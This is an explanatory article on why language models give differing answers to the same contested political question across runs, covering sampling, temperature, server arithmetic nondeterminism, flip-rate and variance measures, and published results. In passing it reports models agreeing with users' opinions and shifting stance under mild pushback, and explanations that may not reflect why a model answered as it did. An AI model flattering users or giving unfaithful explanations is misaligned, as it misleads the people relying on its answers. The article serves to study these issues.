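# Run-to-Run Instability of Language Models' Stances on Contested Political Questions

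## How a language model comes to take a side on a political question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word at a time, choosing each word from those likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When people ask one of them the same political question more than once, its answers sometimes take opposite sides. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models whether China is justified in governing Tibet, using three slightly different wordings. Four of the nine, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sided with Beijing in at least one answer and against it in another. Five models also took both sides on whether children should have the right to make the main decisions about their own lives.

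A synonym or a change of sentence structure may have caused these reversals, but so may chance. The researchers collected one answer per wording, at a setting that makes the choice of words fairly random, so a second answer to the same wording might also have differed. Much of the research on unstable political answers is an attempt to distinguish these two causes.

People consult chatbots about politics, though nobody has a precise count. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information and that 13% get news from them. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Some users want a recommendation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a case in which Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over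 the city council member Nithya Raman. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, note that the models they tried would usually name a party when pressed, even though some developers discourage it. A voter who asks only once can't tell whether the model would answer differently if asked again.

### From word probabilities to an answer

A language model reads the user's text, called the prompt, as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A simple routine draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats with the lengthened text until the answer is complete. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) points out that, because the draw is random, a model asked to predict the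 vote of the same described voter can name the Democrat one time and the Republican another.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether abortion should be legal, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1. The answer is drawn at random according to these probabilities, so about one in ten will be "No", even though the model does not change between answers. If the user also asks for reasons, a "No" will usually be followed by a coherent case against legal abortion, because the model computes each later word from the text so far, and texts that open with "No" mostly go on to argue against.

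A "Yes" in one run and a "No" in another to the same political prompt do not show that the model held two different opinions before it began to write. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates why with a guessing game in which a model is told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". Every game is identical up to that reply, so the model's internal state is identical too. If the model later names 3 in one game and 7 in another, the difference arose when the sampling routine drew the final answer, and no secret number existed beforehand. If the model explains its "No" after giving it, the explanation may also be a rationale unrelated to why it produced that answer.

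The word that determines a model's answer may come partway through the text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) studied answers from GPT-3.5, a long-superseded OpenAI model. At each word of an answer, they substituted other words the model might plausibly have chosen, let it finish the text many times from there, and recorded the outcomes. In many answers they found single words where a different choice changed the outcome, although most substitutions should change only the wording. For example, a model asked for the British head of state names Queen Elizabeth if it has first written that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it has written 2024. Some of these forks occurred at punctuation marks. The finding matters for newer models because many of them write out long reasoning before they answer, and the word that settles a political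 answer may be somewhere in that reasoning.

Developers and researchers can control how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature T before converting scores to probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the 90-to-10 split in the abortion example stays as it is. At 0.5 it sharpens to about 99 to 1, and at 2 it flattens to 75 to 25. In greedy decoding, which people usually call temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable word instead of drawing one at random, so in principle the same prompt yields the same answer every time.

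Greedy decoding makes a model's answers look firmer than the probabilities behind them. A model that gives "Yes" a 51% probability and "No" 49% answers "Yes" every time, as does a model that splits 99 to 1. But a rewording that lowers the probability of "Yes" by two points changes all of the first model's answers to "No" and none of the second's. Some researchers therefore examine the probabilities directly. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) examines those that versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, assign to possible answers to an attitude question. When a company does not expose these probabilities, the only way to estimate them is to ask the question many times and count the answers.

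### What training makes probable

The probabilities come from training, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) divides into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across very large collections of text. People have written at length on both sides of abortion and immigration, so the model learns to continue an argument for either side. At this stage, it may still follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Instruction tuning then teaches it to answer questions, using examples of prompts paired with good responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to each prompt, human raters rank them, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that would rank highly. This makes some political answers more probable and others less,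 based partly on the developer's rulebook and partly on the raters' own judgement of what a good answer is.

The later stages of training seem to make the model's answers more consistent, as well as influence which side it takes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the values that the answers prioritized. Agreement among the ten generally improved after the later training. It was lower for OpinionQA, a collection of public opinion questions on social and political topics, than for everyday moral dilemmas.

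A model may also decline to answer or only set out both sides. Timoneda tested six AI systems with scripted users of varying politics and found that on abortion Google's Gemma refused everyone while OpenAI's GPT took positions. All six agreed with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to express an opinion. Their restraint on abortion reflects choices that developers made in training or added afterwards through instructions and filters. Refusal is also a matter of probability. The model draws its opening words at random from options that include the start of a refusal as well as "Yes" and "No", so it can decline on one run and take a side on the next.

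### What counts as a change of side

A contested question is a political or moral question on which informed people in a society disagree and which no fact settles. Abortion and Catalan independence qualify, but whether climate change is real does not. Some studies also include uncontested questions. Alali and colleagues, for example, asked whether women should have the same rights as men, and all nine models answered yes in every wording. Including such easy questions makes models look more stable than they are on contested ones.

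A stance is the side an answer takes on a proposition: for, against, or neither. Neutral, balanced and declined answers count as neither. A run is one answer from a model with no memory of earlier answers. A flip occurs when one answer is for a proposition and another is against it. If a model supports a proposition in one run and declines to comment in another, the change is not a flip and should be counted separately.

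A model's lean is its average position over many questions or runs. It can stay the same while individual answers flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models a political questionnaire under 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other features. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the result considerably. A model can therefore lean left on average and still often fail to give a left-wing answer to a particular question.

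### Three things that go by the name of instability

Researchers and journalists use "inconsistent" and "unstable" for at least three situations that have different causes and call for different judgements.

The simplest form of instability is a model giving different answers to the same prompt. If the model and its settings are fixed, the answers differ because of random sampling. How much they vary depends on the temperature and on how evenly the probabilities are split.

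A model may also answer the same question differently when it is reworded, because the new wording changes the probabilities of its possible answers. Alali and colleagues tested for this by substituting synonyms and by reversing the question. They asked whether Russia was justified in starting its 2022 campaign against Ukraine and, in a separate prompt, whether it was unjustified. A model that answers yes to both has changed sides. But inconsistent answers don't always mean a change of side. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, some answers were inconsistent because a model responded that it had too little context, avoided the political point, or addressed a side issue in the post.

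Whether two prompts ask the same question is often debatable. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists survey questions related to its own question, "Should abortion be legal?" One asks whether medication abortion should be legal in the respondent's state, and another offers a choice between legal and illegal in all or most cases. A person or a model could answer these questions differently without contradiction.

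Other prompts add new information. Alali and colleagues gave models a short argument against the side they had first taken, such as Turkey's complaint that Greek control of the Aegean islands creates instability, and asked again who was justified. A changed answer may be a fault if one thin sentence is enough to overturn the stance, but it may also be a reasonable response to an argument. Translation falls between prompts that add information and prompts that don't. A question has the same content in Russian and in Ukrainian, but the choice of language is a clue to who is asking.

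Published totals often mix these situations. Alali and colleagues report that stances held steady in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, but the other 98 include changes that followed a rewording, an added argument or a translation. Chance may also have produced some of these changes, because the study collected only one answer per wording. Debevc and colleagues separate the sources more cleanly. They split the total variance of a model's score into the average spread of answers within a single prompt, which comes from the random draw, and the spread of average scores between prompts, which comes from the prompts' design.

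### The questionnaires

Most studies take their questions from existing questionnaires designed for people. The most common is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. It presents 62 propositions with four possible answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. The answers determine a position on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10.

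The site's scoring formula is private, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a model to the resulting scores. They found that 18 propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other shifts the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by only 0.47, so the same change in an answer can look more than twice as large on one axis as on the other. Their analysis also shows that a score near the centre need not indicate moderate views. A model that picks options at random scores there on average, and so does one that always picks the first option listed when the researchers rotate the order of the options.

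Voting-advice applications, such as Germany's well-known Wahl-O-Mat, are websites that compare a user's views on policy with the positions of parties or candidates and suggest the closest match. A typical method, which Atkinson and Saproza use as their benchmark, measures the distance between voter and party on each issue, multiplies it by the importance the voter gives the issue, and adds up the results. The questions concern concrete policies. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) assembled 239 statements from applications in seven European countries, each with 20 to 60 questions, and argues that they give a less biased measure than the Political Compass because they do not depend on a designer's opinion of which answers are left-wing. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* uses the answers that 192 elected members of the Swiss parliament gave to such a questionnaire,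 so models can also be compared with real politicians.

Survey items from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, are the other main source. Each has fixed wording and answer options and comes with the answers of a large sample of Americans. Pew's 2024 abortion question, for example, offers four choices, from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases, with no middle position. Researchers can put the question to a model and compare the result with the distribution of American public opinion. The Political Compass does not allow this comparison because the centre of its chart does not correspond to the average view of any population.

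## How stances are recorded and instability is measured

A questionnaire supplies the propositions, but a researcher has to label each answer as for, against or neither before counting flips between runs. Depending on the labelling method, the count can include flips that didn't happen and miss some that did.

### Reading the stance

In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed answers, which leaves little to interpret. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models statements on topics such as gun control and immigration, with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Such answers are easy to compare between models, but the format can influence them. A model that favours the word "yes" whatever the question will support both a proposition and its opposite, and a simple tally will count this as a change of stance. *Decomposing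 Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates stance from this bias by asking moral questions in two forms, one with "approve" and one with "oppose".

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can skip sampling. Debevc and colleagues ran each Political Compass proposition through the model once per prompt, read the probabilities of the four answer labels, and rescaled them to sum to one. But rescaling ignores every other way the answer could begin. If a model would refuse 95% of the time and divide the remaining 5% evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, the method records an even split and misses the refusals. The method also captures only an immediate answer, so they ran a second version in which the model wrote a free-text reply before they measured which option fitted it.

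Free-text replies are closest to ordinary chatbot use, but they have to be graded. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues limited replies to 50 words, had three models score each one on the five-point scale with the writer's identity hidden, and used the median score. For replies from seven models with downloadable weights, any two graders chose the same category (for, against or neutral) 70 to 78% of the time. For replies from three closed models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, they agreed only 40 to 58% of the time. Hedged replies may explain part of this gap. *PoliticsBench* (2026) uses agreement between graders to indicate how clearly an answer takes a side.

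Three members of the research team also graded 200 of the replies. In 80.5% of cases, their median score fell on the same side the model graders chose. Two human graders chose the same side 76% of the time on average, compared with 79% for two model graders. All 200 replies came from the models with downloadable weights, so nobody checked the model graders on replies from the closed models, where they disagreed most.

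The choice of grader can more than double a flip rate. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms in a question, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and counted how often the free-text reply changed sides. For the models with downloadable weights, the rate was 9.8% using the median of the graders' scores, 7.8% using Command A alone, and 20.5% using Llama 4 Scout alone. The average shift in stance hardly depended on the grader. A one-point difference in grading has little effect on an average, but near the neutral midpoint it can change whether a reply counts as having switched sides.

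Graders also give inconsistent verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two models comparing pairs of answers for quality reversed about 14% of their verdicts when they judged the same answers again. Suppose a model takes the same side in every run, but a grader misreads one answer in ten as the opposite side. Two answers will appear to disagree whenever the grader misreads exactly one of them, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The grader would also miss 18% of real flips, so random errors like these pull measured flip rates towards 50%. A majority vote of three such graders would reduce the false flips to about 5% if their errors were independent, but models trained on similar text probably misread some of the same answers.

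### What to do with "neither"

The flip rate also depends on how researchers treat neutral and declined answers. For example, a model might support a proposition in five runs, oppose it in one and decline to answer in four. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, five contain one answer for and one against, so the flip rate is 11%. If the researcher discards the declined answers, only 15 pairs remain, and the same five flips give a rate of 33%. If every change of category counts, including moves to and from "neither", the rate across all 45 pairs is 64%.

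This choice matters most for free text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the models could answer freely, 21% of replies gave no verdict, compared with 2% or less in two versions that asked them to choose a verdict from a fixed list. Forcing a choice therefore turns many non-answers into stances, which can then flip.

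The handling of near-ties affects measured instability. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), another study of model graders, found that disagreement between repeated gradings fell from 21.2% to 19.3% when narrow wins counted as ties. Retrying refused prompts can also hide non-answers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added a description of the user to the prompt, they resubmitted refused prompts up to five times, so a model that declined five times and then took a side was recorded as taking that side.

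### Scores for disagreement

Most measures start from p, the probability that a run supports the proposition. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* applies this to votes by running a prompt K times and estimating p as the share of runs that predict a Democratic vote. It then defines consistency as the larger of p and 1 − p, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

The pairwise flip rate is the probability that two runs take opposite sides. If every answer is for or against, the first run can support the proposition and the second oppose it, with probability p(1 − p), or the reverse can happen with the same probability. The flip rate is therefore

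2p(1 − p).

If p is the probability that a model answers "for" and every other answer is "against", the probability that two independent runs give opposite answers is 18% when p is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5. If some answers are "neither", this probability is twice the probability of "for" multiplied by the probability of "against".

Some published instability rates are based on more than two runs. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, for example, report how often five runs of the same prompt include answers on both sides of the midpoint. If a model has a 90% chance of answering on one side and a 10% chance of answering on the other, five runs will include both sides 41% of the time, but two runs will disagree only 18% of the time. Comparing a five-run rate from one study with a two-run rate from another can therefore suggest a difference in stability that may not exist.

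Normalised entropy measures how widely answers spread over several categories. If there are K categories and pₖ is the share of runs in category k, the score is

−(Σ pₖ log pₖ) / log K.

Normalized entropy is 0 when every run gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are spread evenly across all the categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used it with five possible verdicts and 15 runs per dilemma. If one of the 15 verdicts differs from the rest, the score is 0.15, about the average they found for DeepSeek V3 (0.157). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043. Entropy does not depend on what the categories mean, so an even split between "for" and "neither" scores the same as one between "for" and "against".

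Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the distributions of answers to two prompts. Call the distributions P and Q, and let M be their average. The divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. This measure can reveal changes that greedy decoding hides: a fall in support from 99% to 51% leaves the greedy answer the same but gives a divergence of 0.27. The fall from 51% to 49% that flips every greedy answer gives only 0.0003.

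In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) extended the measure to many prompts at once. They found the central distribution that is closest on average to all the others, then averaged the divergences from it. The maximum on their scale is about 0.46 with two possible answers and 0.56 with three, so a score of 0.23 on a two-answer question is half the maximum. Single answers can be unreliable even when divergence is low. For example, a model that splits evenly between "for" and "against" under every wording has a divergence of 0, but two of its runs disagree half the time.

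Another approach borrows from research with human coders, who classify texts by hand. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, use Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

One measure of stability scores how well a model's repeated classifications of the same texts agree, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. It is calculated within one prompt, by having a model classify the texts 30 times, and across automatically generated paraphrases of the prompt. Its developers recommend that researchers investigate any prompt scoring below 0.8. Some of the low scores they found came from formatting, because the model wrote a sentence about the environment when they had asked for a code number.

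The correction for chance makes alpha hard to compare between sets of questions, because alpha can differ even when the model's answers are equally repeatable. Suppose two runs disagree on 5% of propositions. If the model supports half of the propositions, chance disagreement is 50% and alpha is 0.90. If it supports 95% of them, chance disagreement is 9.5% and alpha is 0.47.

### Distance on a compass

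For questionnaires that produce coordinates, researchers can measure how far runs fall from their centre. The centre is the average position (x̄, ȳ), and the score is the average over runs of

√((x − x̄)² + (y − ȳ)²).

If four runs score (−5, −4), (−5, −2), (−3, −4) and (−3, −2), their centre is (−4, −3), and each run is about 1.4 points from it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar approach to measure the spread of thousands of completed Political Compass tests.

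A distance between positions is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (2025), which studies genres rather than politics, uses random points as its baseline. Reworded queries about the same genre gave positions 0.20 apart on average, compared with 1.08 for random points. On the Political Compass, one axis is also noisier than the other. Debevc and colleagues calculated that random answering produces a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, so a combined distance mostly reflects economic answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the variance over four runs separately for each axis. However, no compass distance detects changes in individual answers that cancel out.

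### Separating chance from wording

None of these scores shows by itself how much of the instability comes from random sampling and how much from the wording. Splitting the variance does. Code support as 1 and opposition as 0, and let pⱼ be the probability of support under wording j. If each wording is equally likely,

total variance = mean of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of the pⱼ.

The first term is the sampling variance, which is the variance between runs of the same wording, averaged over wordings. The second is the prompt variance, which is the variance of the average stance across wordings.

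Consider an invented example in which a model answers four wordings of one question.

| Wording | Runs in support | Variance within the wording | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.09 | 18% |
| B | 80% | 0.16 | 32% |
| C | 40% | 0.24 | 48% |
| D | 70% | 0.21 | 42% |
| Average | 70% | 0.175 | 35% |

The sampling variance is the average of the third column, 0.175. The prompt variance is the average squared distance of each wording's share in favour from the mean of 0.70. Those distances are 0.20, 0.10, −0.30 and 0, so the prompt variance is 0.035. The two variances add up to 0.21, the variance of all the answers together (0.70 × 0.30). Wording accounts for one sixth of this total, even though wording C turns a majority in favour into a majority against.

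Doubling a variance gives a flip rate, the probability that two runs disagree. Two runs of the same wording disagree 35% of the time on average, and two runs whose wordings are drawn independently at random disagree 42% of the time. Only the extra seven points come from wording. Because independent draws give the same wording a quarter of the time, the rate rises to 44% when the two wordings must differ.

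The split between sampling variance and prompt variance depends on temperature. With greedy decoding, the model in the example would always support the proposition under wordings A, B and D and always oppose it under C. Sampling variance would fall to zero, but prompt variance would rise from 0.035 to 0.19. Debevc and colleagues saw a similar shift in real models when they lowered the temperature. They also divide prompt variance into contributions from language, instructions, answer labels and other prompt features.

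### How many runs are enough

A share estimated from n runs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If the true probability of support is 0.7, the standard error is 0.145 with 10 runs and 0.046 with 100. The range within two standard errors of 0.7 is 0.41 to 0.99 with 10 runs and 0.61 to 0.79 with 100. Ten runs therefore can't establish that a model supports the proposition more often than not. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

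Using too few runs also makes wording look more important than it is, because estimated shares differ by chance even when the true shares are the same. In the four-wording example, a researcher with ten runs per wording would calculate an average prompt variance of about 0.048 instead of the true 0.035. With 100 runs per wording, the average would be about 0.036. With one run per wording, as in the study by Alali and colleagues, a researcher cannot separate variation due to wording from variation between runs.

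Two runs can be enough to estimate an average over many questions or people. Atkinson and Saproza asked a model twice for a voting recommendation for each of 6,022 survey respondents and got the same party in 85% of cases. With so many respondents, the standard error of that figure is under half a percentage point. But two runs can show very little about how stable the advice to any one person is. The parties' shares of all recommendations barely changed between runs, so comparing only the totals would have missed the 15% of people whose recommendation changed.

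### The noise floor

Changed answers after a rewording are evidence that the rewording had an effect only if answers change less often when the prompt stays the same. The rate of disagreement between runs of an unchanged prompt is called the noise floor. On a test of logical reasoning in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 gave different answers to two equivalent versions of a problem 14.3% of the time. It also gave different answers on 6.3% of problems when the prompt was unchanged, so rewording added only eight percentage points.

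How often answers change when the options are reordered and how often they change on repetition should be measured over the same number of runs. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested whether reordering the options changed three closed models' answers to exam questions. Four orderings give more chances for disagreement than one repeat, so the study compared two runs with the same order against two runs with different orders. In this comparison, reordering changed answers about as often as repetition did for two of the three models.

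Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured the effect of small edits and the noise floor differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They report that small edits to a dilemma, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which they consider within the noise floor of 8.3%. The 8.3% is the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, while the 7.5% comes from comparing one new run with the most common of three earlier verdicts. Chance produces fewer disagreements in the second comparison. If a dilemma has two plausible verdicts, a floor measured the same way as the 7.5% would be between one third and two thirds of the reported one, or roughly 3 to 6%. Small edits therefore probably had a modest effect of their own. Retelling the dilemma from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above either floor.

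Two different prompts can disagree less often than the noise floor of one of them. Suppose a researcher switches from wording D in the example, which has 70% support and a floor of 42%, to wording A, which has 90% support. A run of D and a run of A disagree 34% of the time, which is less often than two runs of D, even though the switch raised support by 20 points. Repeating both prompts, as *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* recommends, solves this problem. The average floor of D and A is 30%, and the disagreement between them exceeds it by four points, which is the square of the difference in support (0.2²).

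The floor is also an estimate, subject to error. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), which measured a floor of 5.37% from two runs, points out that a temporary service fault during one of them would look the same as a less stable model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* repeated 920 identical prompts days to weeks after the first collection. Differences measured over that long a gap also include the effects of any changes to the service, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether next month's answers will match today's.

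Even a rate well above the floor depends on which questions the researcher chose. Any model will look less stable if the questionnaire is full of questions on which it is close to undecided. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was close to undecided than on those where it was certain.

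### Why a score near zero may not mean centrism

Random answers to the Political Compass average out to the centre. The variances that Debevc and colleagues calculated imply that even one randomly answered questionnaire would typically score within about two points of zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. Other failures can look like a political position. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end unless the researchers vary the order of the options.

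Debevc and colleagues examined individual propositions to distinguish moderation from random answering. They counted how often the model's most probable answer was one of the two "strongly" options, and how often it pointed in the left-libertarian direction that earlier studies had found. Random answering would put each share at 50%. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, chose a "strongly" option for nearly 80% of propositions, but its answers pointed left or libertarian exactly half the time. It landed near the centre because strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out. When the researchers told the much larger Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist, its answers on economic propositions became more moderate in tone but still mostly leaned left. The share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

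A score near zero can also come from a stable mixture of left-wing and right-wing positions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) codes answers to 46 policy questions as +1 if conservative and −1 if not, and compares 41 models with 60,000 survey respondents. A model that gives the conservative answer to half of the questions has an average of 0 and the highest possible variance, 1. This variance is between questions, so it doesn't measure whether the model would answer the same way again. Repeating the questionnaire can distinguish a stable mixture from random answering, because only a stable mixture gives the same answers each time.

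## What changes when the same prompt is run again

The same prompt can produce a different answer on a second run for two reasons. The program deliberately picks words at random, using probabilities the model computes, and the servers that run the model do not always compute exactly the same probabilities. The random picking causes most of the variation at ordinary settings. The differences in the computed probabilities are why even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee a repeatable answer.

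### The random draw

Lowering the temperature stabilises a model's answers far more on questions where it strongly favours one answer than on questions where it is almost evenly split. Suppose a model splits 90 to 10 on one question and 55 to 45 on another. At a temperature of 1, two runs disagree 18% of the time on the first question and 49.5% of the time on the second. At 0.5, the first rate drops to 2.4%, but the second only drops to 48%. Even at 0.1, two runs on the second question still disagree 21% of the time.

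Researchers can't always choose the temperature of the newest models. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) ran eight frontier models at their providers' default settings because the interfaces have no common temperature control. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, some reasoning models reject a temperature of zero.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

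A computer keeps a limited number of significant digits, so it rounds as it adds. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with three-digit arithmetic, in which 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of rounding, the result can depend on the order of the additions. On a real computer, adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

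A model's scores come from long sums, and their last digits depend on the order in which the chip adds the terms. Servers process prompts from many users in batches, and the software chooses a fast order of addition for each batch size. The number of other people using the service can therefore change a score's last digits, although no text passes between users' prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a widely used serving program, gives the same explanation.

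Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time, although many engineers had blamed the variation on the chips' parallel cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order. An identical batch gives identical scores, but a user can't see or control what else is in the batch. Answers can also vary because servers often store their computations for text they have already processed, and reusing them changes how many tokens the chip handles at once. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces differences between answers to this reuse even when the server handles one request at a time.

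The effect on the text can be large. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers used the same order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 texts matched.

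*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports a similar result for three models that used software tools to carry out tasks in Polish. Of 180 pairs of runs with identical prompts at temperature zero, only 100 produced identical output. In 43 of the other 80, the outputs already differed at the first step.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a rounding difference changes the chosen word only when the two leading scores are close. If a model splits 55 to 45 between "Yes" and "No", the two scores differ by about 0.2. At 50.1 to 49.9 they differ by only 0.004, so a much smaller error can reverse them. A one-word answer involves only one such comparison, while a long answer involves hundreds. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that models that write shorter answers are less likely to be affected. It also shows that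 this numerical noise alters word probabilities at higher temperatures. This hardly matters for stances, since a shift from 55% to 54% leaves the flip rate almost unchanged.

Reasoning models are more vulnerable to run-to-run variation because they write so much before answering. *M-GATE* notes that an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which batch size, the number and type of chips, and numerical precision all changed reasoning models' answers under greedy decoding.

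None of these tests used contested political questions, but they suggest that rounding differences in server arithmetic will rarely flip a one-word answer unless the model is almost exactly undecided, and may do so more often when a long text precedes the stance. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed, which makes the random draw repeatable, does not remove these rounding differences. Fully repeatable serving exists, but according to *LLM-42* (2026) it is used mostly for debugging and verification. Users of public chatbots are therefore exposed to variation from both the random draw and rounding.

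### How often political answers change side

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran the broadest test of repeated political prompts on 2026 models. They ran each prompt five times on each of ten models at the default temperatures, using questions about the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some prompts contained a political premise, such as the claim that immigration puts pressure on public services. The table shows the results for these prompts, 230 per model in each format. "Both sides" is the share of prompts whose five answers fell on both sides of the neutral midpoint. "Spread" is the average gap between a prompt's highest and lowest scores on the five-point scale.

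| Model | Forced choice: both sides | Forced choice: spread | Free text: both sides | Free text: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 0.10 | 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0.09 | 3.5% | 0.55 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.5% | 0.50 | 2.2% | 0.57 |
| Command A | 0% | 0.02 | 0.9% | 0.30 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0% | 0.01 | 7.4% | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.4% | 0.11 | 7.0% | 0.64 |
| Mistral Large | 0.4% | 0.05 | 2.6% | 0.40 |
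| Llama 4 Scout | 5.2% | 0.31 | 4.8% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.7% | 0.74 | 10.4% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17.0% | 1.49 | 17.4% | 0.94 |

Most of these models almost never change sides in a forced choice. The rates of changing sides in a forced choice were similar when prompts contained politically loaded terms instead of premises, at 10.9% for Qwen, 8.7% for DeepSeek, 4.3% for GPT-6 Luna and at most 2.6% for the rest.

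These are five-run rates, so the flip rate between two runs is lower. Five runs form ten pairs, and at most six of those pairs can disagree, which happens when the runs split three to two. The two-run rate is therefore at most 60% of the five-run rate, which is about 10% for Qwen and 2% for GPT-6 Luna in the forced-choice column.

Answers change in strength much more often than they change sides. Qwen's forced-choice scores had an average spread of 1.49 points, but 83% of its prompts never produced answers on both sides. Even if the other 17% all had the maximum spread of four points, that 83% would still average about one point. A user might therefore see "agree" in one run and "strongly agree" or a neutral answer in the next. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed a milder version of this pattern in free text. Its scores varied by about half a point, and only 1.3% of its prompts produced answers on both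 sides. Some of the free-text variation may come from the models that graded the replies, which agreed poorly with each other when scoring the three closed models.

Three features of the study limit how far its rates apply elsewhere. Default temperatures differ between services, so a model's answers can look stable because its provider chose a low setting. All the repeated prompts contained loaded terms or premises, which may push a model more firmly to one side than neutral wording would. The three closed models are not their developers' most capable, so the rates may not apply to the more capable ones.

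A stance score also doesn't capture changes of emphasis. Bagal and colleagues repeatedly asked models to list the main themes in the same set of customer comments. When Claude Opus 4.8 read 1,000 comments, about 77% of the themes in two runs had no counterpart in the other run. The comments weren't political, and choosing themes from a large collection is a more open-ended task than taking a side. But a model could similarly support the same political proposition in two runs for different reasons, which a flip rate wouldn't count as a change.

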